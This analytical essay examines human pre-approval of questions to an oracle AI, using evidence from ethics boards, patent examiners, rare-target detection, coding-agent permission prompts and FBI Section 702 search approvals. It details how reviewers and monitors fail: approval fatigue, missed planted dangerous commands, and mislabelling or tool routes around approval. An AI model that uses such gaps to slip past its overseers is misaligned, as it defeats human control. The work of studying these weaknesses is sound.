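Many trials test treatments that turn out not to work, and Hunter points out that delaying these trials causes no deaths. An estimate based on one famous success therefore exaggerates the usual loss of life. But even if only one trial in fifty were as valuable as ISIS-2 and the rest were worthless, an eight-month delay would still cause an average of about 130 deaths per trial.

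The claim that less review would bring treatments sooner is more doubtful. The eight months in ISIS-2 came from asking patients for consent, which Hunter argues researchers should do even if no board requires it. Likewise, if a careful asker would check an oracle's answer before using it anyway, the time spent checking isn't a delay caused by the panel.

Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while a board deliberates, so the total amount of research stays about the same, and presumably so does the number of lives it saves. This is right when a project would have waited for its researchers' time anyway, because the two waits overlap. But if they would have started at once, the review delays the result, even if they do other work in the meantime. Similarly, a postal service can deliver the same number of letters every day whether each letter takes one day or ten.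 And when each question to an oracle depends on the last answer, the asker has little else to work on during a review, unless they have several chains of questions going at the same time.

The comparison between lives lost and lives protected is the weakest premise, because hardly anyone has measured how many lives review protects. According to Hunter, the best evidence is indirect and comes from boards' letters explaining their decisions. Most of the harms the boards identified were minor. That may favour the critics in medicine, but it doesn't apply to an oracle, since a bad answer about a virus could hurt far more people than a bad trial.

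Consent makes another difference. Pearce's case depends heavily on the right of dying patients to accept risks for themselves. He imagines a terrorist who infects every member of a review board with his own fatal disease, and argues that the members would soon meet more often and tolerate more risk. The example shows that delay does reviewers little harm. But someone who asks an oracle how to alter a virus would impose the risk on strangers, and a dying patient can't consent for them.

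Someone can accept all four premises without wanting less review, because faster review would save many of the same lives. The board that cut its turnaround from 63 days to 18.8 got most of the available benefit and still reviewed its studies. Hunter, who thinks the estimates of lost lives are far too high, also wants boards to eliminate delays that don't improve their decisions, such as those caused by several committees reviewing the same study.

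### When review is not the bottleneck

A two-day wait for approval makes no difference to a project that will spend the next six months waiting for a laboratory. The best recent evidence on where research is delayed comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

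Much of the time AI saves on analysis and writing seems to lengthen the queue for experiments. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

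If an oracle's answers join a backlog of ideas waiting to be tested, prior review barely slows the laboratory. It always has something to test, so it finishes as many experiments as before. The exception is an answer so much better than the rest that the laboratory would drop everything else to test it. A two-day review would delay that test by two days.

The survey only modestly supports this conclusion. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so the sample may contain too many heavy users of AI. More than half of the scientists didn't say that their bottleneck had moved downstream. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that Codreanu acknowledged the study didn't examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, and a backlog of poor ones wouldn't be much of a bottleneck. None of the scientists had to get each question approved, so the study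 can't show what would happen if they did.

Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can propose and test ideas entirely on a computer, while in physical fields checking the model's output means running the experiment. Review would therefore be the slowest step mainly in mathematics, software and similar work. The delay would do little harm in mathematics, where results keep their value, but it could do much more in computer security, where people can test a repair within minutes and may need it the same day.

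An oracle might also remove the bottleneck in testing, since one good answer about experimental design could save a laboratory months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If the panel delays questions that would speed up testing, it also delays every idea waiting to be tested. Those questions probably deserve priority even when nobody's life depends directly on the answer.

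### When the imagined harm is enormous

The break-even rule favours delay too much when the possible harm is very large. A large enough harm multiplied by even a minute probability exceeds any loss from waiting, so a reviewer who can imagine how a question could lead to the end of humanity can always justify holding it back.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers the most extreme case. He estimates that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses the potential for at least ten trillion human lives. He still concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay loses only a small fraction of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of 1% of that time,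 or ten million years.

On the same assumptions, delaying the whole future by two days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about six in a trillion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so the rule would justify almost any delay to almost any question and would no longer help the panel decide which questions to worry about.

The result depends on counting people who may never exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people now have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400 years, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which allows a risk of up to 97%. If people would gain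 only 20 years, the same calculation allows a risk of up to one in three.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research makes progress, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon lowers the risk, and waiting gains little if there is hardly any progress. He suggests that for many settings it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. One form of that pause could be a period in which the system answers only approved questions, although Bostrom is discussing when to launch, not the review of questions.

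His model suggests that a panel should keep reviewing a question as long as another day of review reduces the expected harm by more than the day costs. Suppose a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and that a second day would catch another 20% of dangerous questions and a third day another 5%. The second day then reduces the expected harm by $20,000 and the third by $5,000. If each day costs $10,000, the panel should stop after the second.

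People can also use very large numbers to argue for too little review. Someone could multiply 170,000 deaths a day by the 40 days that a chain of questions takes and blame the panel for 6.8 million deaths. That would be true only if the chain led to the end of all death and nothing else stood in the way, which is about as speculative as the reviewer's extinction scenario.

The panel's limited hours partly resolve the problem. Twelve reviewers with 60 hours a day between them can't examine every remote possibility, and time spent on a far-fetched danger leaves less for likelier ones. Even a reviewer who accepts Bostrom's figures from 2003 therefore has to rank questions by how probable the danger is and how likely the panel is to recognise it. If the reviewers wouldn't recognise a dangerous question, *s* is zero and the delay prevents none of the harm, however great it would be.

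## What makes review meaningful, and what a heavy load does to it

Meaningful oversight is review by people who have the information, time, competence and authority to stop dangerous questions, and who measurably do so. For a panel that vets an oracle's questions, an outsider could check four conditions:

1. Reviewers understand each question and know roughly what the answer will be. An auditor can ask them to write down the answer they expect and later compare it with the oracle's.
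2. They have enough time. The auditor can look at how many minutes each reader spent on a question, and whether that number falls on busy days.
3. They can refuse without penalty. They can't if a refusal takes an hour of paperwork and an approval takes one click, or if people who refuse often lose their seats on the panel.
4. The panel stops a known share of the dangerous questions it receives.

A panel could have knowledgeable, unhurried and independent members and still miss most dangerous questions, so someone has to measure the share it stops.

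### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants. As Naito summarises it, people must be able to monitor such a system and to detect and address anomalies. Article 14 also requires that they be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

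These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

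Article 14 comes close to the conditions on understanding and authority, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. It calls for effective oversight, yet without a required share to measure against, a regulator would have trouble proving that a company's oversight was ineffective.

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give everyone a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, and can avoid responsibility when the official doesn't.

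An oracle's operators could make the same mistake by admitting more users or allowing riskier subjects because a panel exists. Suppose the panel stops a share *s* of dangerous questions, but the confidence it creates multiplies the number of dangerous questions by *m*. The number that get through changes by a factor of *m*(1 − *s*), so the panel does more harm than good if this exceeds one. If the panel stops 80% of dangerous questions, their number would have to grow more than fivefold for the panel to do net harm. If it stops 14%, an increase of more than about 16% is enough.

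One reply to Green is that a weak check is better than none, but this assumes that everything else stays the same, which he doubts. A better reply is that the officials he discusses have a different task from the panel's. They have to decide whether to overrule an algorithm that may usually be right, whereas a panel member reads a question written by another person and has no recommendation to defer to. This removes one source of error, unless the panel starts using an AI tool to summarise the questions, but members can still make mistakes through haste or boredom.

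Naito cites Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without having any real control over it. A reviewer with ten minutes per question would be in that position, which weakens another possible defence of oversight, that it makes a named person responsible.

Green still wants checks on agencies' use of algorithms. He would have agencies show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An oracle's operators could do this by testing the panel before they admit any users.

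### What happens when reviewers have less time

American patent examiners provide unusually good evidence because each step up the pay scale cuts the hours they may spend on an application by about 10 to 15%, while the work stays the same. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications that the patent office decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners probably don't get easier ones.

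The average examiner's grant rate rose by 3.8 percentage points with the first promotion and was 18.6 points higher by the highest grade. When Frakes and Wasserman also allowed for years of experience, the total increase up to the highest grade was about 10 points. The office granted 68% of applications in the study. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and less often objected that an invention was obvious, which is the objection that takes the most time to prepare.

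The extra patents seem to have been worse ones, which suggests that the increase in grants didn't come from better judgment. After examiners were promoted, the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, accepted a smaller share of the inventions those examiners had approved. The last promotions also free examiners from having a senior colleague sign off on their work, which could explain some of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because grant rates also rose at the lower grades, where the senior colleague still had to sign.

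The rules affect which kind of error hurried reviewers make. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it. Granting also requires almost no written justification. A panel could reverse the presumption, so that a question goes to the oracle only if a reviewer explains why it is safe. Hurried reviewers would then tend to refuse harmless questions instead of approving dangerous ones. I doubt that this would last without strong support from the operators, because people whose questions are refused complain and resubmit them, which adds to the load. Reviewers could also start pasting in the same explanation every time.

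The study shows that experienced professionals become more lenient under a time limit, even when they have more hours than any oracle panel is likely to get. Because these examiners still had at least ten hours per application, the study doesn't show how much worse a panel would do if it cut an hour's reading to half an hour.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People tend to miss things that seldom appear, even with unlimited time. In the experiment that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1% of them, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

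Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the X-rays the 14 radiologists read in that time showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, which might have made them more careful, although people would probably take more care when they think the patients are real.

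Detection can fall much further for even rarer targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one question in 10,000 is dangerous, an oracle panel's targets would be even rarer, at 0.01%.

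The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before they raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The studies showed signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the paper's average.

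Reviewers can miss more dangerous questions without losing skill if they become more reluctant to refuse. In a simple model, a reviewer gives every question a mental score for suspicion. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless questions and 2 for dangerous ones. A reviewer who refuses everything above 1 stops 84% of dangerous questions and refuses 16% of harmless ones. After months in which nearly every refusal turns out to be a mistake, the reviewer might raise the threshold to 2.5. The reviewer would then refuse only 0.6% of harmless questions, but would stop only 31% of dangerous ones.

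One well-known experiment found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short study proposals. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% during the session. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier. With few unethical proposals left, they seem to have widened their idea of what counted as unethical.

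Feedback may explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every decision whether they had been right, since they usually learned that there had been nothing to find. The students got no such feedback. An oracle panel might start out like the students, then relax as approved questions keep turning out to be harmless. This is a guess, because reading a question differs from searching an image, and even in the students' rarest condition, bad proposals were hundreds of times more common than the one in 10,000 assumed here.

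### Permission prompts from coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software, now make millions of people small-scale reviewers by asking their permission for individual steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

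Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve a high share of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

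The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the results would have to be wrong by a very large margin for this kind of review to count as meaningful.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 cases to users who had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

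*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Users who stop reading prompts may still be paying attention. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Anthropic's agent turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

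Users seem to look harder at larger, less frequent requests. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. They probably reject many of these plans because they wanted something different, rather than because they saw a danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans.

A panel of twelve that spends three person-hours on each question is in a much better position than these users. Each member reads about five questions a day, and does so as their main work rather than as an interruption to it. But if only one member reviewed each question, for ten minutes, each would decide 30 questions a day and would have decided more than 50 by the end of the second day.

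### What a 99% approval rate shows

If a panel reports that it approves 99% of questions, that could mean the askers know the rules well and drop dangerous questions before submitting them, or that the reviewers have stopped reading.

The approval rate can't distinguish these explanations when danger is rare. If *p* is the base rate, the share of questions that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the panel stops, and *f* the share of harmless questions it refuses, then

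approval rate = 1 − *ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 1 in 10,000 questions is dangerous (*p* = 0.0001) and two panels refuse the same share of harmless questions, a panel that stops every dangerous question has an approval rate only 0.01 percentage points lower than one that stops none. At 5,000 questions a year, that is an average difference of one approval every two years.

The reviewer who stopped 31% of dangerous questions in the model above would approve about 99.4% of all questions. For a more skilled reviewer, dangerous questions might average a score of 4 instead of 2. With the same threshold of 2.5, this reviewer would also approve about 99.4% of all questions but would stop 93% of the dangerous ones.

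An auditor can learn a little more from the reasons for refusals. At 99% approval, the panel refuses 50 questions a year. If it refused all 50 because of missing signatures, its members may be checking the form without thinking about the question. Even if all 50 refusals were thoughtful, the auditor wouldn't learn from them what the panel had missed.

### Planted test questions

The operators can test the reviewers by submitting dangerous questions of their own. A small team writes these questions and sends them through ordinary users' accounts. If the panel approves one, the system keeps it from reaching the oracle. The reviewers know that such tests occur but not which questions are tests.

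Hospitals and airports have shown that this is practical. Evans and colleagues gave their planted X-rays invented names and medical histories, and no radiologist reported noticing one during normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that many countries require airports to use a similar system. Software adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener it was a test once they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

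If a panel with a 99% approval rate stops 90 of 100 dangerous questions planted by a test team, its members are evidently reading, and the approval rate is probably high because the askers are careful. If it stops only 14, they are not reading closely enough or don't know what to look for. The test team should also plant some unusual but harmless questions, because a panel could stop every dangerous question by refusing anything unfamiliar.

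A hundred tests would give a fairly precise estimate of how often the panel stops dangerous questions. If it stopped 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%. At three person-hours each, the tests would take 300 person-hours, or five days of the whole panel's time. With one real dangerous question every two years, the operators would need 200 years to collect 100 cases.

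The tests would probably also make reviewers more alert, because a hundred planted questions among 5,000 real ones would make about 2% of the questions dangerous, some 200 times the assumed base rate. The extra alertness is welcome, but it means the test results hold only while the tests continue. It is also uncertain how much the tests help compared with other uses of the same hours. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

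A bigger problem is that real dangerous questions may not resemble the planted ones. Becker and colleagues asked people to find either a T or an O among similar letters. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding that letter in the real trials, but not the other one. Likewise, a panel that often sees planted questions about viruses might become very good at stopping those but no better at recognising a dangerous question about financial markets.

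The panel's test results would then overstate the share of dangerous questions it stops. Suppose it stops 90% of dangerous questions of the kinds the test team thinks of, and 10% of all others. If half the real dangerous questions are of those other kinds, the panel stops only 50% overall.

The operators can reduce this error by asking outside specialists to invent new kinds of test and counting only the panel's first encounter with each kind. They can't eliminate it, because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. Even for known dangers, the team has a reason to avoid the most realistic questions, since writing down a promising new way to make a virus more dangerous is itself a risk.

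### When the danger is in an answer nobody can foresee

Suppose a delivery company asks the oracle for a fast way to find the shortest route through a thousand towns. The panel has approved dozens of questions like this, and the answers have saved some fuel. This time the oracle finds a method that is fast for every such problem. Mathematicians have shown that such a method could be adapted to break most of the encryption banks rely on.

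A computer scientist on the panel might know of the connection. But nearly everyone in the field expects that no such method exists, and refusing the question on those grounds would mean refusing thousands of ordinary questions about scheduling and transport. For stranger discoveries, nobody on the panel would know of any connection.

More reading time doesn't help here, because the words of the question don't contain the information the reviewer needs. Suppose reading could reveal the danger in at most 70% of dangerous questions, and the share a reviewer finds in *t* hours is 0.7 × (1 − e^(−2*t*)). A reviewer then finds 61% of dangerous questions in one hour, 69% in two and 70% in four. Going from one hour to four cuts the panel's throughput from 20 questions a day to 5, and 30% of dangerous questions still get through. The numbers are invented, but some ceiling of this kind will exist whenever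 the oracle can surprise its reviewers.

Naito points out that someone checking a thermometer knows the reading will be a temperature, but someone checking an AI's output doesn't know what kind of statement to expect. A person reviewing the question has even less information, and the problem gets worse as oracles improve.

The panel can limit surprises by restricting the form of the answer. If the delivery company may ask only which of ten routes is shortest, the oracle can't give it a general method that might be dangerous. But the company then has to supply the ten routes itself, and the oracle can't discover a better one.

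Operators could also hold back surprising answers for a second review. Reviewers would write down what they expect before approving a question, and a checker would compare the oracle's answer with that expectation before the asker sees it. If 15% of answers were surprising, and each took as long to review as a question, the panel would get through about 17 questions a day instead of 20, before counting the checker's time. Operators could use the share of surprising answers as a rough measure of how often the panel approves questions without knowing what it is approving.

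In the delivery example, this second review would probably work, because the computer scientist would recognise the method on sight. It would not catch an answer that looks ordinary but has a hidden use, or one that no reviewer can follow. The panel could withhold every answer it doesn't understand, but those may include the discoveries people built the oracle for.

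## How prior approval of each search has worked at the FBI

Since April 2024, FBI staff have needed approval before each search of a large store of foreign communications for information about an American. The rule resembles prior review of questions put to an oracle AI, and auditors have examined its results closely.

The store exists because of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This section, which Congress added in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. When an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives the communications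 of only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its national security investigations. Its staff can search these communications by name, phone number or email address.

### Who approves a search

A lawful search has to pass a three-part test. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, must know specific facts that make the search likely to find some, and must word the search so that it returns little else.

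The 2024 law that extended the approval requirement to every search lets either a supervisor or an attorney give approval, and the FBI chose to use only attorneys. The best evidence on how this has worked is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report on the rule's first year by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

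An agent who wants to search the database for an American fills in a form and sends it to an attorney in the same field office or at headquarters. If the attorney approves, the agent marks the search as one about an American, enters the reasons, the attorney's name and the date of approval, and then runs the search. Staff may search without approval if the search could help prevent a death or serious injury.

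An agent needs the approval of both a senior attorney and the FBI's deputy director to search for an elected official, a political candidate or a journalist. An attorney must also approve every batch, a group of searches run together on a single justification.

Several staff wanted trained supervisors to share the work, because attorneys in the busiest offices had so many requests. Others said the process already ran without undue delay. The deputy director decided to keep the work with attorneys for now, and the Inspector General advised that any change should start with a small, monitored trial.

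### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI's yearly counts of searches about Americans run from December to November:

| Year to November | Searches | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Software leaves out Section 702 data by default; attorneys approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Stricter discipline; approval for all batches |
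| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Approval extended to a filtering tool |

Searches fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2024, but 98% of that fall had happened by November 2023, five months before universal approval began. The 2021 figure is unusually high because one investigation into foreign hackers produced a huge number of batch searches. If the comparison starts from 2020 instead, 94% of the fall still came before universal approval.

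The main cause of the fall in searches was probably a change to the software in the summer of 2021. Until then, a search of the FBI's databases included the Section 702 data unless the user chose to leave it out, and many staff searched it without realising. After the change, users had to choose to include it. Searches of the Section 702 data dropped straight away, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the FBI's search procedures every year, could see no other explanation.

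Universal approval may still have greatly reduced the remaining searches, which fell by another 90% in the year it began. But the FBI had introduced stricter disciplinary rules the summer before, and nobody has tried to separate the causes. The number of searches rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase.

### What the auditors found

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check every search that FBI staff mark as being about an American, usually starting the following week. In the rule's first year they reviewed 9,089 searches, including repeats, and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules.

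Of those, 68 failed the three-part test. In 37 cases the user made a typing error, and in another 13 the user left out a limit, such as a restriction to one type of case. Only 18 searches, about one in 500, lacked enough facts to justify them. The attorneys could hardly have prevented most of the other 50 errors, because the user ran a different search from the one an attorney had approved.

Before the FBI required approval for every search, staff had run batch searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. In 2021, 9.4% of the searches auditors reviewed failed the legal test. The share fell to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the first year of universal approval.

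Much of this improvement came early, when only large batches and sensitive searches needed approval. Another likely cause is that, from late 2021, users had to explain their reasons in their own words. Before that, they could pick a stock reason from a menu, and the court doubted that this produced a real justification. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes writing out the reasons made users think through the legal test.

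The benefit of approval is clearest for batches. From 2019 to 2021, batches produced tens of thousands of improper searches, because one bad justification could cover a whole batch. The FBI began to require approval for every batch in September 2023, and auditors have since found only two batch searches that failed the test. Staff also run fewer batches. They ran 5 in the spring of 2025, compared with 51 in the spring of 2022.

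Approving searches in batches saves reviewers a lot of time. In the year to November 2025, attorneys approved 3,486 searches this way. Staff ran 15 batches in the first half of that year. If the second half was similar, each approval covered more than a hundred searches on average.

A low error rate doesn't show how many bad searches the attorneys stop. The audits cover only completed searches, and an agent who knows that a lawyer will read the request may drop a weak one before submitting it. A former deputy director, Paul Abbate, said he had refused several sensitive requests, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. But the FBI keeps no record of such refusals. The Inspector General recommended that it start one and suggested a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without giving Americans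 any more privacy. Without a record, an outsider can't work out what share of improper requests the reviewers stop, and knowing that share is one of the conditions for meaningful oversight.

### Searches that skipped approval

Whether a search needs approval depends on how the user labels it. The auditors also checked 11,165 searches that staff had marked as about foreigners and found that 66 (0.6%) were about Americans. At that rate, every 100,000 searches marked as foreign would include about 600 about Americans, most of them without approval. One person working from outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 errors. The problem was much larger in 2021. The auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches that year, and over 90% of the errors marked an American as a foreigner.

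Most of these mistakes seem to have been accidental. But one employee marked an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification. Others found ways to read their results without giving reasons, until the FBI changed the software in September 2023 to require reasons before a search would run. In the first year of universal approval, 49 searches that met the legal test went ahead without an attorney's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months.

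A filtering tool left a larger gap. After running a search, users could pick a person from a list of those who had communicated with a target and see only that person's messages. The auditors learned of the tool in August 2024 and later concluded that each use was a new search. The software hadn't required approval for these searches or recorded them, so nobody knows how many there were. The FBI turned the tool off in early 2025 and brought it back once the software recorded each use and prompted users with the usual questions.

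The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, describes this as a systematic violation of the 2024 law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a milder account, in which officials had not originally thought of narrowing results as a separate search. The auditors thought most uses would probably have met the legal test, since each only narrowed an earlier search. Even so, the official count for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount, and Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, warned Congress in testimony that the true number of searches could be much higher.

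The FBI's own audit office has never been fully staffed. During the Inspector General's review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. The unit was checking the same searches as the Justice Department's lawyers, who found that it didn't yet have the expertise to do the job alone. The legal requirement that the department audit every search was due to end in April 2026, but the Inspector General recommended that the lawyers continue their audits after that.

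The good audit results from 2024 and 2025 may give an incomplete picture. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that a secret court opinion of 17 March 2026 describes serious abuses of Section 702 that affect Americans' rights. The government had still not published the court's order in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

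### Delay and the searches nobody ran

FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that attorneys generally approved ordinary searches promptly. But some sensitive requests took weeks or months. They had to go through the deputy director, who often asked for more information or sent requests back to be narrowed. Some of the staff who described these delays thought such searches deserved the extra care.

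The attorneys can respond quickly largely because they receive few requests. The 9,089 searches come to about 36 per working day for the entire FBI. Assuming ten minutes each, reviewing them would take six hours of attorney time a day. In 2021 the FBI ran nearly 12,000 searches per working day. At that rate, approving each one would have taken about 2,000 hours a day, or 400 attorneys reading for five hours each. Universal approval was practical largely because the change to the software had already eliminated most of the searches.

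Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that staff had stopped running searches they should run, and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. They suggested that the long form, repeated audits and fear of punishment discouraged staff. Staff called losing access to the data after a bad search "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Many searches find nothing, which makes the paperwork seem even less worthwhile.

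Employees' fear of discipline was out of proportion to the punishments. By November 2024 the FBI had dealt with more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary rules and found negligence in six. But the investigations sometimes took months, and an employee could lose access to the data in the meantime.

No one has shown that the FBI missed a threat because staff didn't run a search. The officials were mostly reporting what they had heard, and none of the interviewed staff who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they may not have wanted to admit it to an inspector. The fall in the number of searches can't settle the question, because it includes accidental and improper searches as well as any useful ones that staff gave up.

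### Should a court approve the searches?

Critics of Section 702 want the FBI to get a warrant from a judge before it looks at Americans' communications. The government objects mainly that this would cause delay. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told the Senate that a warrant requirement would amount to a ban in practice. He argued that many requests would fail the legal standard for a warrant, and that the rest would require long filings and time the FBI often doesn't have when a threat is developing.

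The FBI's experience gives this some support. If a request can wait months for one senior official to approve it, a court could be slow too. The court would also receive many requests, since the 7,413 searches in 2025 come to about 30 per working day.

Civil-liberties groups reply that the FBI should not approve its own searches. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Congress should either require a warrant or let the law lapse. In response to concerns about delay, supporters of a warrant point out that reform bills usually make exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent to a search. Some bills would require a warrant only to read the messages a search finds. Under those bills, a judge would see far fewer than 30 requests a day, because many searches find nothing.

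These answers address much of the problem of delay, but they are weaker on Wray's point about the legal standard. According to ODNI, staff used at least 786 of the search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the person they were searching for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. A victim has usually done nothing that would justify a warrant. An exception for consent would help only if the FBI already knew whom to ask.

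The government also says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a reason to keep the programme, but it has little bearing on whether searches about Americans should require a warrant, because the agencies would still collect and read foreigners' messages without a warrant.

At least one judge has partly agreed with the critics. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a New York case in which a federal court held that the government should have had a warrant for some of its searches.

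Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The White House wanted Congress to extend it without changes, but Congress couldn't agree and postponed the expiry to 12 June. The House rejected another extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the old law still governs orders made before it lapsed, so the approval rule presumably still applies.

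That court approval expires on 17 March 2027. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress took office, while Wyden and others opposed any renewal without major reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Good audit results could not have satisfied all the critics, because many object to the FBI approving its own searches even if it makes few mistakes.

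### What carries over to an oracle

The 2021 software change is probably the most useful example for an oracle's operators. They could send every question to a weaker AI system unless the user deliberately chose the oracle and explained why. This would keep many ordinary questions away from the reviewers without anyone having to refuse them.

They could also prevent the FBI's most common errors by having the software send the oracle exactly the text that the reviewers approved. The filtering tool shows that they would also need to look for less obvious ways of asking a question. For example, a button that asks the oracle for more detail submits a follow-up question even if the user types nothing.

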